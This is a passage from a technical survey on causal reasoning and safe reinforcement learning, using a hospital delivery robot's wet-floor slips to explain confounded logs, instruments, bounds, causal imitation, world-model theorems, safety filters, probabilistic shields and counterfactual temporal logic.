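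The log is also not enough to confirm that the graph is right. Bareinboim and colleagues describe d-separation, a criterion for determining from a graph which variables must be independent once others are known. If the data violate those independences, the graph is wrong. But here arrows join all three pairs of variables, so the graph implies no independences, and no log of these variables could show that it is wrong. If the operators also slowed down for heavy loads, and heavy loads affect slipping, the adjusted figures are wrong.

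Adjustment does not remove chance error either. Three slips in ten fast trips on wet floors give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, which includes the 10% slip rate for slow mode on wet floors. If the operators had never driven fast on a wet floor, the log would contain no data for estimating the slip rate in that case.

### When nobody recorded the wet floors

Without the wetness column, the hospital has only the bottom row of the table. The model above fits that row. So does a model in which wetness is irrelevant and driving fast reduces the slip rate from 9% to 5%. The two models lead to opposite choices of speed, and a million more trips recorded in the same way would not help distinguish them. The effect of speed is therefore unidentifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions do not determine it.

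Estimating an action's effect from records of past decisions can produce large errors. In a medical example by Bareinboim and colleagues, one treatment would cure 40% of all patients, but doctors give it only to the oldest fifth, for whom no treatment works, so nobody in the records is cured by it. The same problem affects an MDP fitted to logs. In another of their examples, a store manager's hidden errors affect both the recorded orders and the stock. When the store is empty and the manager orders nothing, the probability that it will be full the next day is 10% according to the records, but 82% if an automated system takes the same action.

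#### Experiments and online learning

One remedy is to choose the speed at random. The floor then has no influence on the speed, so the raw slip rates differ from the causal ones only by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between slip rates of 16.1% and 5% requires about 120 trips at each speed, and the robot would slip about 25 times in total.

Reinforcement learning does something similar when the robot learns from its own trials. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that conditional probabilities are causal in this setting because no unobserved variable influences both the agent's exploratory actions and its rewards. If the policy chooses the speed from the robot's recorded observations and a random number, a hidden wet patch can affect the choice only through those observations. They conclude that causal models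 can help most in offline learning, where an agent typically learns from the experience of others.

The argument depends on recording the policy's inputs. If the policy uses camera images but the log contains only the robot's position, learning from the log is subject to the same confounding as learning from human operators' data. Safety layers can also cause confounding. Suppose a separate controller slows the robot whenever its own sensor detects water, and the learner has no access to that sensor's readings. The robot's actual speed then depends on wetness that the learner cannot observe, although the commanded speed does not. The learner can still estimate the effect of commanding fast mode with that controller switched on, but not the effect of driving fast.

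#### Instruments

If experiments are too dangerous, the hospital may find an instrument, which is something that has already varied the robot's speed much as an experiment would. According to *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025), an instrument must be independent of the hidden confounder U, affect the action, and affect the outcome only through the action.

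Suppose the manufacturer delivered half the hospital's robots, chosen at random, with fast mode as the default, and the operators could override it. Those robots drive fast on 60% of their trips and the others on 40%, and the slip rate of the first group is 2.2 percentage points higher. Dividing this difference by the 20-point difference in fast trips (2.2 ÷ 0.2) shows that driving fast adds about 11 percentage points to the risk of slipping, provided that the trips the default changed are typical. This estimate agrees with the adjusted figures and doesn't require a record of the floor. But if the robots with the fast default also had newer tyres, the estimate would include the effect of the tyres, and the error could not be detected from the log.

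Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, uses airline tickets as an example. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a program could wrongly learn from the records that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument, since they change the price but not the demand. Shao warns that these methods often need strong assumptions that real applications may not satisfy.

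#### Bounds

The last option is to give a range for the slip rate. The robot drove fast on half the trips and slipped on 5% of those. Had it also driven fast on the other half, it might have slipped on none or all of them. Its slip rate would therefore be between 2.5% and 52.5% if it always drove fast, and between 4.5% and 54.5% if it always drove slowly.

Each range is always as wide as the share of trips on which the operators chose the other speed. More data of the same kind do not narrow the ranges, but further assumptions do. If the engineers are sure that neither speed would have led to slips on more than 30% of the trips driven at the other speed, the upper limits fall to 17.5% and 19.5%. The ranges still overlap, so the hospital does not know which speed is safer.

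Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, learns a lower bound Q on the best return the agent could obtain after action x in state s:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) [R(s, x) + γ Σ T(s, x, s′) V(s′)] + (1 − P(x | s)) [a + γ min V]

R and T are the average rewards and the transition probabilities in the log, V(s′) is the highest Q in the next state, and a is the lowest possible reward. P(x | s) is how often the demonstrator, whose behaviour produced the log, took action x in state s. The formula uses the logged data for those cases and assigns the lowest possible reward and the worst next state to the rest.

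Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the video game Pong. The demonstrator hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that cannot see the opponent overrates shots to the centre because they nearly always succeed in the data. In Pong and 11 other Atari games with parts of the screen hidden, Causal-DQN scored an average of 1.04 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. A standard algorithm trained on the same data scored 0.10. Another that learned by playing the masked games itself scored 0.13, but Li and colleagues stopped training after a million steps and note that this algorithm usually starts to improve only after three million. Its low score therefore shows that Causal-DQN learned faster, but does not show that Causal-DQN would end up with a better policy.

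In Pong, Li and colleagues hid only parts of the screen that a player does not need in order to win, but a robot has to know about a wet floor to drive well. In the slip log, if a slip counts as −1 and its absence as zero, the lower bound is −0.525 for fast mode and −0.545 for slow mode, so a robot that maximises the bound drives fast. The fast-mode bound is correct, since the actual slip rate of 16.1% is well below 52.5%. However, a correct worst-case bound does not ensure that the robot ranks its options correctly, and here it chooses the more dangerous mode.

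### Learning from demonstrations

Hidden confounders can also make a robot perform worse than the people it copies. The operators drove fast on half of all trips and slipped on 7% of trips overall. A robot that cannot detect wetness and copies only how often they drove fast would drive fast half the time, whether or not the floor was wet, and slip on 10.6% of trips. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point about cloning the decisions of a doctor who has information the program lacks.

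Shao and colleagues distinguish confounders that the expert can see from noise that nobody sees. The condition of the floor is a confounder of the first kind if the operator looks at it. The noise might come from a sticking wheel that changes the robot's speed for a second or two, and so affects both the recorded speed and the robot's position. Plain imitation treats the extra speed as something the operator intended. Their algorithm uses the part of the log from before the wheel stuck as an instrument, because it helps to predict the robot's current state but is independent of the current noise. The method requires the noise to be additive and to fade within a known number of steps. They note that if the noise is not additive, one can obtain only bounds. The longer the noise lasts, the older the usable part of the log is, and the less it helps to predict the current state.

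Their imitator also uses the recent history to infer what the expert saw. For example, if the operator slowed down a moment ago, the floor is probably wet. This inference is sound for a log of the operator's driving, but not once the robot drives itself, because its own decision to slow down is not evidence that the floor is wet. A robot that still makes the inference might slow down once by chance, treat this as a sign of a wet floor, and keep driving slowly.

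Imitation can fail even when the relevant information is visible, because a policy may rely on features that accompany the expert's actions but do not influence them. This is called causal confusion. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl, and the robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. In the corridor, cleaners may put a yellow sign beside every wet patch, while the operators slow down because they see the floor shine. A policy that slows down for yellow signs would match the demonstrations perfectly but drive fast over a wet patch where a cleaner had forgotten the sign. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern as low error on the training data and poor performance once the policy acts.

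The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that more data can make a causally confused imitator worse. It also describes experiments on three robot tasks in which programs learned a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. Causal confusion occurred even with many comparisons.

It helps to break the correlation on purpose, for instance by putting a sign on a dry floor and watching whether the operator slows down. Pfrommer and colleagues need only the ability to choose the starting state to do this. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert, and they tested it on two simple simulated control tasks. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) found signs of the problem in natural imitation settings but validated its remedy only in simpler synthetic ones. A later method, Causal-ACT, from *Improving Generalization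 Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), learns which inputs matter while it learns the policy.

### Counterfactuals that no experiment can settle

Suppose that in a perfect experiment with randomly chosen speeds, the robot slips on half of its trips at either speed. Two structural causal models fit this result. In both, a hidden condition U, such as the exact position of a film of water, is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

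- Speed is irrelevant. The robot slips if U = 1, at either speed.
- Speed reverses the outcome. In slow mode the robot slips if U = 1, and in fast mode it slips if U = 0.

Now the robot slips in fast mode, and the hospital asks whether it would have slipped in slow mode. To answer, we infer U from what happened, change the speed in the model, and work out the new outcome with the same U. In the model where speed is irrelevant, the slip implies U = 1, so the robot would have slipped anyway. In the model where speed reverses the outcome, the slip implies U = 0, so slow mode would have prevented it. Both models predict the same results for every experiment on speed, however large, because no trip can take place at both speeds, so these experiments cannot show which answer is right.

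Experiments can still narrow the range of possible answers. At the adjusted rates, 1,000 trips in fast mode would produce about 161 slips, and the same trips in slow mode about 50. Slow mode would therefore have prevented at least 111 of the 161, or 69%, and possibly all of them. These bounds apply to slips on trips whose speed was chosen at random. For any single slip, or for the fall in Gumi, a definite answer requires the equations or a measurement of U. Counterfactual temporal logic can express such questions precisely, but the answers still depend on the model.

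### Robust agents and causal models

A robot might also learn causal knowledge without being given a causal graph. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes good decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose the robot chooses its route before it can see the floor. Going by the far wall adds 30 seconds, and the near lane adds an average of 100 seconds if the floor is wet and nothing if it is dry. The near lane is better if the probability of a wet floor is below 30%. An observer tells the robot that someone will dry the floor with probability q, and raises q until the robot changes its route. If it switches at q = 40%, the remaining 60% of the original probability must equal 30%, so the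 robot's decisions imply that the floor is normally wet half the time. The observer can also change other things, and if a new cleaning schedule affects the robot's choice but moving the yellow sign does not, the decisions reflect that cleaning, not the sign, makes the floor wet. By combining enough such changes, Richens and Everitt recover the graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise.

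The theorem has the following assumptions:

- The agent makes optimal decisions under every local change to the environment's variables and every random mixture of such changes. A local change alters one variable without regard to the others, for instance by drying the floor.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, and the observer knows the utility function.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
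- The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a variable has no effect on the expected utility.

A second version assumes a limit on the agent's regret instead of optimal decisions. The recovered model is then approximate and may omit weak causal links. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

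The restriction on what the decision may affect excludes MDPs, where each action changes the next state, so it excludes most of what a robot does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper on this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

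### General agents and rare events

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues many goals in a single environment, which its actions can change. The environment is a fully observed MDP without a reward. It has finitely many states, its transition probabilities are fixed, and every state can be reached from every other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals written in temporal logic, such as "reach the ward, then return to the charging station", or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

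To extract a transition probability P, the observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's action reveals which one is more likely to succeed. With enough such choices, the observer can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the robot manages goals with 50 subgoals and δ is 10%, the estimate of a 10% slip probability is off by at most 6.4 percentage points. For the 2% slip rate in the near lane, the limit is 3 points, so the estimate could be anything from zero to 5%. To reduce that limit to half a point, the robot would have to manage goals with more than 1,700 subgoals. Low-probability transitions are often the ones that matter most for robot safety, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn them.

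They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not learn any model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem does not cover. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to policies that act partly at random and to environments the agent sees only in part. The extension to partly observed environments has limits. For example, if all states look the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case nobody can recover them from the policy.

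A robot needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals than to cope with many changes to its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that a transition model need not determine the causal relation between two variables that change at the same time. If a yellow warning sign and a wet floor always appear in the same time step, the robot can plan well without knowing which depends on the other, but it needs to know once someone starts leaving signs on dry floors.

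### An explicit causal module

Both theorems show that if an agent already performs well, its policy encodes a model. They don't show that adding a causal module, a separate component with a graph and equations, makes a robot safer. The agent can be an ordinary neural network without such a module. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

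Richens and Everitt prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is sufficient to find good policies after the environment changes, but someone must first obtain that model. If a module learned from the log without the wetness column, and its graph included no hidden common cause, it would calculate correctly but still recommend fast mode.

Richens and colleagues see a case for explicit models. If a capable agent has to learn a model anyway, designers might as well build one they can inspect, and several AI safety proposals need a predictive model to check plans before an agent carries them out. They also suggest extracting the model from a capable agent for this purpose. That could be useful for common events, but for rare events such as falls, their error bound is weakest relative to the size of the risk.

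Both theorems also define success by the agent's assigned task, which may not include safety. If the penalty for a fall is too low, even a robot with a perfect causal model will take the near lane past the stairs.

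## Theorems on combining the methods

Even when the penalty for a fall is too low, engineers can keep the robot off the stairs by putting a safety filter between the learner and the motors. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal filter does not reduce performance in the long run. Many researchers expect safety filters to reduce performance because they also block trials from which the robot could have learned.

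### Learning inside a filter

Oh et al. require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Their safe set Ω* is the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the robot forever, whichever of the MDP's possible outcomes occur. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes are in Ω*. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. The learner treats this filter as part of the environment, so it proposes an action and receives the reward for the action the filter returns.

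Suppose the robot can drive fast past the stairs in 50 seconds, drive slowly past them in 60, or go round by the far wall in 90, and only driving fast can end in a fall. The filter replaces "fast" with "slow", so the learner's three options take 60, 60 and 90 seconds, the best of which is 60. A planner with a list of the safe actions would choose between 60 and 90 seconds and also get 60.

The proof makes this comparison in every state. In the filtered environment, the best achievable value satisfies

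V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

where φ(s, a) is the action that comes out of the filter and s′ is the state that follows it. For the planner, the equation has a in place of φ(s, a), and the maximum covers only the safe actions. But when a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, so both maxima cover the same set. With γ below one, the equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal. A policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment is therefore within ε of the best policy that never fails, as long as the same filter stays on.

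The theorem also guarantees that a robot that starts in Ω* stays there throughout training, whichever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges here if its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. Alshiekh and colleagues had proved a similar result for shields. Oh and colleagues add that, in their setting, the algorithm converges to the best policy among those that never fail.

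That comparison group is demanding. If the near lane has a 2% risk of a fall on a wet floor, a perfect filter closes it and every trip takes 90 seconds. Trips averaged 75 seconds under the constrained MDP that allowed 0.01 falls per trip.

A conservative filter slows the robot more. If it also replaced "slow" with the far wall, the best time would be 90 seconds, and no amount of training would recover the lost 30 seconds. By the same argument, the learner would approach the best policy that the filter permits, which may be much worse than the best safe one. A filter that lets some unsafe actions through no longer guarantees safety, and a learner rewarded for speed may learn to favour those actions. A perfect filter may also be impossible. If the length of a slip follows a Gaussian distribution, every action has a tiny probability of carrying the robot into the stairwell, so Ω* is empty.

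Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated car in the standard Safety Gymnasium benchmarks. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They trained a cautious fallback policy and built two filters from it. One used a neural network's estimate of whether the current state was safe. The other, a predictive filter, simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback policy after each proposed action.

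Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter had no violations. The filter that relied on the network's estimate had some, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filtered learners earned at least as much reward as these two baselines. On the circle task, the simulating filter also made learning faster, probably because pursuing the highest rewards there leads a learner to drive so fast that it hits the wall.

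These results agree with the theorem but cannot confirm that no reward was lost, because neither filter was known to be perfect and the highest reward achievable safely is unknown. The violation counts cover only the task policy's 100,000 to 150,000 training steps, not the two million steps used earlier to train the fallback policy. The simulating filter's guarantee also requires an exact simulation of the car, which was possible here because the car was simulated.

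### Rules without a deadline

Engineers can make the rule the objective instead of filtering the actions of a reward-seeking learner. The robot then learns to maximise the probability of satisfying a formula in LTL, the temporal logic used for shields. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that for most formulas no algorithm can guarantee a good result after a limited number of trials.

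Yang and colleagues consider a guarantee called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The engineers choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy must satisfy the formula with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm with this guarantee exists for a formula exactly when some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether the formula holds. This is true of "reach the ward within 30 steps", but not of "eventually reach the ward" or "never enter the stairwell".

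The proof uses two environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. In a corridor version, the robot waits in a lobby with two call buttons. Each time it presses the correct button, there is a probability p that a porter comes and takes it to the ward. Each time it presses the wrong button, there is the same probability that a porter takes it to a storeroom, where it stays. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that always presses the correct button eventually reaches the ward with probability one, while a robot that always presses the wrong button never does.

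Until a porter comes, the robot can only guess which button is right, and with probability (1 − p)ᴺ no porter comes in N practice presses. To keep the probability of a wrong choice at or below δ, the robot needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. With δ at 5%, this is 230 presses if p is 1%, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The robot does not know p, so no fixed number of presses is enough for every lobby. The result holds even if the robot can practise from any state it likes, as in a simulator.

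The rule "never enter the storeroom" leads to the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula without a fixed horizon. For each one, there is a run that would satisfy or fail the formula if it continued in the same way forever, but a later event can still reverse that result, however long the run has lasted. They build a pair of environments like the lobby around that run.

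A deadline removes the problem because events too rare to learn about are unlikely to happen before it. Suppose the robot must reach the ward within 30 presses, and the engineers accept a probability of success up to five percentage points below the best possible. If p is below about 0.17%, even the right button succeeds less than 5% of the time, so either choice is acceptable. If p is higher, about 1,350 practice presses are enough. To prove the general result, Yang and colleagues add progress towards satisfying the formula to the state, reward satisfying it, and apply a known algorithm for fixed-length tasks.

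Learning can still succeed under the theorem, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on a problem like the lobby, with p between 10% and 0.1%. The algorithms learned, but the number of samples they needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising as p fell.

Some methods respond to the difficulty by changing the objective. The simplest change is to add a deadline. Plain LTL needs 100 terms to express "slow for 100 steps", so researchers have designed more compact languages. Other methods relax the formula using a parameter such as a discount factor, and the relaxed version approaches the original as the parameter approaches its limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these relaxed versions are learnable at any fixed parameter value. But a guarantee for the relaxed version doesn't carry over to the original formula,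 and how well the two agree can depend on the unknown probabilities.

Other methods require more knowledge of the environment. If the hospital knows that a porter comes with a probability of at least 0.1% per press, the formula gives 2,302 presses. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that uses such a minimum probability, and another that requires knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. A third kind of method keeps the formula and reports the ε it has achieved when time runs out, but that ε can be one, which means the policy may be as bad as possible.

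### Shields from measured probabilities

Shields avoid this impossibility result because engineers supply the model, but the model's probabilities usually come from trials as well. Suppose the robot slips on 4 of 100 test crossings. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 would permit the crossing because the estimated risk is 0.04. However, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.10. If the true slip rate were at the upper limit, the probability of four or fewer slips in 100 crossings would be only 2.5%. A shield that uses this limit instead of the estimate would block the crossing. If slips continued at 4%, the engineers would need about 1,900 crossings to bring the upper limit below 0.05.

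*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes such an interval for every uncertain transition in the model. All the intervals must contain the true values at once, so each gets only a share of the permitted error. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have at most a 0.005% chance of missing the true value. Four slips in 100 crossings then give an upper limit of about 0.18 on the slip probability.

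The method uses these intervals to build a shield that limits the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues' example of the lift and the two shortcuts limits the risk of a fall to 50%. A shield in that example had to interfere with some safe policies because it had no information about what the robot would have done on the other floor. The robust shield gets this information by making the policy divide up a risk budget in advance. Before the lift moves, the policy could assign 100% to the upper floor and zero to the lower one, for an average of 50%. The robot may then take the shortcut on the upper floor but not on the lower one.

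If the engineers know only that the lift goes to the upper floor between 40% and 60% of the time, the budget must hold in the worst case. The upper floor can then have a budget of at most 83%, since 0.6 × 83% is about 50%, so the robot may take the shortcut there with a probability of up to 83%. Besides the safety guarantee, the paper proves that the shield loses none of the reward that safe policies could earn, provided that it uses exact worst-case risks and its model does not merge states in a way that hides relevant history. Here "safe" means safe for every probability in the intervals, so the shield may block a policy that is safe only at the true probabilities.

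In tests on two variants of each of three simulated environments, shields built from plain estimates often missed the required safety level when data were scarce. The robust shields met it but earned lower rewards, which improved with more data. In one environment, the smallest samples gave such wide intervals that no robust shield existed. Each evaluation measured safety on only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence for these shields than the measured rates.

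Sampling also cannot show that a transition is impossible. A robot that never slid three cells in 10,000 trials might still do so on the next. The method therefore requires either a complete list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for each one, which is the same knowledge that makes LTL objectives learnable.

### Shields that change during learning

The robust shield needs samples of every action in every state, including the states beside the stairs, so in that paper they come from a simulator. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead collect data while the robot learns under the shield. They assume that the engineers know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. After every 1,000 episodes, their program recalculates the intervals and builds a new shield from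 them.

Such a shield can use either limit of an interval. For the crossing with 4 slips in 100, a robust shield uses the upper limit of 0.10 and blocks the crossing, while an optimistic shield uses the lower limit of 0.01 and permits it. The robust shield is more cautious, but it prevents the robot from collecting data about the actions it blocks, so their intervals stay wide and the shield continues to block them.

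To escape this, Brorholt and colleagues let the robot choose a random action on 5% of steps, without regard to the shield. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, the robot missed better routes in two of the five simulated environments. However, on a 30-step trip, the robot has about a 79% chance of taking at least one unshielded step, so the method cannot guarantee safety during training.

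With robust intervals, the final policy was not always safer either. In a collision-avoidance task for aircraft, the agent first found a mediocre route and collected most of its data there. The shield then rated that route as safer than alternatives with little data and kept the agent on it. In the corridor, a near lane with 4 slips in 100 trips has an upper limit of 10% on its slip probability, while a far wall with no slips in three trips has an upper limit of 71%. A robust shield that falls back to the option with the lowest upper limit would send the robot down the near lane, past the stairs.

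The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In a test with two roads, each 100 steps long, the more rewarding road carried a risk of failure. The final policy failed in 40.1% of runs when the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, but took the safe road and never failed when the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead. Most of these experiments used an interval method that adapts quickly but has no finite-sample guarantee. The variant with a guarantee sometimes needed more data than the robot had collected.

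### Temporal logic with interventions and counterfactuals

Model checking an MDP gives the probability that a rule holds under one policy. After an accident, the hospital may want to ask about another policy, and about the particular trip that went wrong. Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025), in *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes*, present a logic for such questions called PCFTL, for Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic. Its main addition is the operator

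I@t . P≥p(φ)

which is true if φ would hold with probability at least p had someone made the intervention I, usually a change of policy, t steps before the end of the observed path. At t = 0 it is an interventional question. For example, if the robot switches to the cautious policy now, will it stay out of the stairwell for the next 30 steps with a probability of at least 99%? With t = 5, the question becomes what would have happened had the robot switched five steps earlier, under the same random influences. With t = 0 and no intervention, the operator reduces to the ordinary one. PCFTL can also compare two interventions by the difference in their probabilities.

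Kazemi and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual case with a robot whose next position is its current position plus its commanded movement plus random noise. The robot starts at (0, 0), and after three steps it is at (1.3, 2.1), inside a forbidden region where x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2. Subtracting the current position and the command from the next position gives the exact noise at each step, which was (0.5, 0.35) on the last one. Replaying the three steps with the same noise but a more cautious policy puts the robot at (0.9, 1.4), outside the region.

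In an MDP with discrete states, subtraction cannot recover the noise, and several structural causal models fit the same transition probabilities. PCFTL uses one of them, the Gumbel-Max model. For each possible next state s′, it draws an independent number G from the standard Gumbel distribution, then selects the state with the highest value of log P(s′ | s, a) + G. This reproduces the MDP's transition probabilities exactly. To replay an observed step, the program draws sets of these numbers and discards those that would have led to a different state. If the observed step was a slip with a probability of 2%, it discards an average of 49 out of 50 sets.

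Researchers favour this model because it satisfies an assumption called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, it would also have occurred under the intervention, unless the intervention raises the probability of some other outcome j by a larger factor than that of i. In the earlier example, the robot slips half the time at either speed, so under this assumption a robot that slipped in fast mode would also have slipped in slow mode. PCFTL therefore excludes the rival model in which changing the speed reverses the outcome.

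The stability assumption also narrows the range that experiments give to a single answer. The adjusted slip rates alone imply that slow mode would have prevented between 69% and 100% of the slips in fast mode. Stability implies that slow mode never causes a slip that fast mode would have avoided. All 50 slips per 1,000 trips in slow mode are then among the 161 in fast mode, so slow mode prevents exactly 111, or 69%. The assumption is reasonable for speed, but it may be wrong for an action such as sudden braking, which might prevent some slips and cause others.

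### Precise estimates of the wrong quantity

PCFTL also takes the MDP's transition probabilities as given. An earlier version of the work, *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022), states that each background variable may affect only one variable in the model, which rules out hidden confounders. A shield also needs protection from hidden confounders if engineers estimate its probabilities from logs of other people's decisions.

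In the hospital's slip log, the raw slip rate is 5% in fast mode and 9% in slow mode, but after adjustment for wet floors the rates are 16.1% and 5%. Suppose engineers who have no record of the floor build a robust shield with a threshold of 8%. With 100 trips at each speed, the upper limits are 11.3% for fast mode and 16.4% for slow mode, so the shield blocks both. With 10,000 trips at each speed and the same raw rates, the intervals shrink to about 4.6–5.4% and 8.4–9.6%. Because these intervals allow for chance but not for confounding, the shield now blocks slow mode, which is safer, and permits fast mode, in which a robot using the shield slips at about twice the threshold rate.

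Recording whether the floor was wet would correct this. With enough trips, the shield would allow both speeds on dry floors and block both on wet ones, where even slow mode has a slip rate of 10%. Without that record, the engineers could use the causal bounds instead of the statistical intervals. The upper limits would then be 52.5% for fast mode and 54.5% for slow mode, and the shield would block both no matter how many trips were logged. Data from the robot's own trials, as in Brorholt and colleagues' method, avoid this error if the robot's choices depend only on inputs that the log records.

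### How guarantees compose

Suppose the hospital combines a shield whose intervals all contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence and a camera that labels every floor on a run correctly with a probability of 99%. If the intervals and the labels are right, the shield limits the risk of a fall to 5% per run. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the risk of a fall on a single run is at most 5% + 1% + 5%, or 11%. The bound does not require the failures to be independent. If they were, the figure would be 10.7%.

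Over many runs, the labels' 1% and the shield's 5% accumulate, because the labels and the shield can fail on any run. The intervals' 5% counts only once, because the intervals are either right or wrong for as long as the shield stays the same.

The sum is valid only if the components' assumptions are compatible, and those of some theorems in the preceding sections are not. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER assumes Gaussian disturbances, which leave the safe set in Oh and colleagues' theorem empty, so engineers can't claim both guarantees for the same robot. Oh and colleagues also assume a fixed filter. An adaptive shield changes the learner's environment at every update, so their convergence result can apply only after the updates stop. In three of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, updates temporarily lowered the reward while the policy adapted to the new shield.

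Reusing data can also invalidate a guarantee. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded transitions to estimate from which states in a given region a robot can stay in that region for N steps with high probability. The confidence level holds when the region is chosen in advance and each of the N steps of the calculation uses separate data. It does not automatically apply to a region that a program finds by searching with the same data. Because the paper's shield reuses data and updates repeatedly, the paper describes it as a practical template that still needs a separate certificate.

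Suppose engineers test 20 speed limits, all slightly too high, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The engineers can test the chosen limit again on fresh data, or reduce the error allowed in each test to 0.25%, which keeps the total chance of error at most 5%. Tangri and Calliess's Dejavu divides its error allowance for the same reason.

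Other assumptions have no failure probability to add to the sum. For example, the hospital may have collected the slip log without recording a common cause of speed and slipping, and no confidence level covers that possibility.

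## Simulation experiments with learned policies and formal safety layers

Oh and colleagues prove that filtering does not reduce reward in the long run if the filter passes every safe action and blocks every unsafe one. In practice, filters also block some safe actions, and learners train for a limited number of steps. Simulation experiments measure how much reward is lost as a result. They can also expose faults in a program that its underlying theorem does not cover.

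### Replacement, projection and masking

Suppose the hospital robot is near the stairs, which it may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and its learned policy proposes 0.8. A safety layer can replace the proposal with any safe command, such as stopping or a random safe speed. It can project the proposal onto the nearest safe command, 0.2, as a barrier filter does. Or it can mask the unsafe speeds beforehand, as a pre-shield does, so that the policy never proposes 0.8.

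Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared all three on two simulated tasks. In one, a motor had to keep a pendulum upright. In the other, a simplified drone that could move only in a vertical plane had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained five learners, including two versions of PPO, on each task with ten random seeds each. Training lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the drone.

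The safety layer in these experiments came with a proof. For each task, the researchers computed a safe set of the kind in Oh and colleagues' theorem for disturbances within a fixed limit. This set was not necessarily the largest one. All three methods used the same set, so differences in reward came from how they changed the commands.

Krasowski and colleagues counted safety violations throughout training. The filtered learners had none, while the unfiltered ones kept leaving the safe set even after their rewards had levelled off. In the drone task, the filtered learners whose unsafe commands were replaced with random safe ones earned the highest average reward, and this method intervened less often than projection.

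Projection did worse even though it changes each command as little as possible. It always picks a command at the edge of the safe range, which tends to leave few safe commands at the next step. In the corridor, a robot that always approaches the stairs at the limit soon has almost no room left. After several unsafe proposals in a row, small rounding errors can leave the optimisation without a solution, so the program needs a backup controller after all. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

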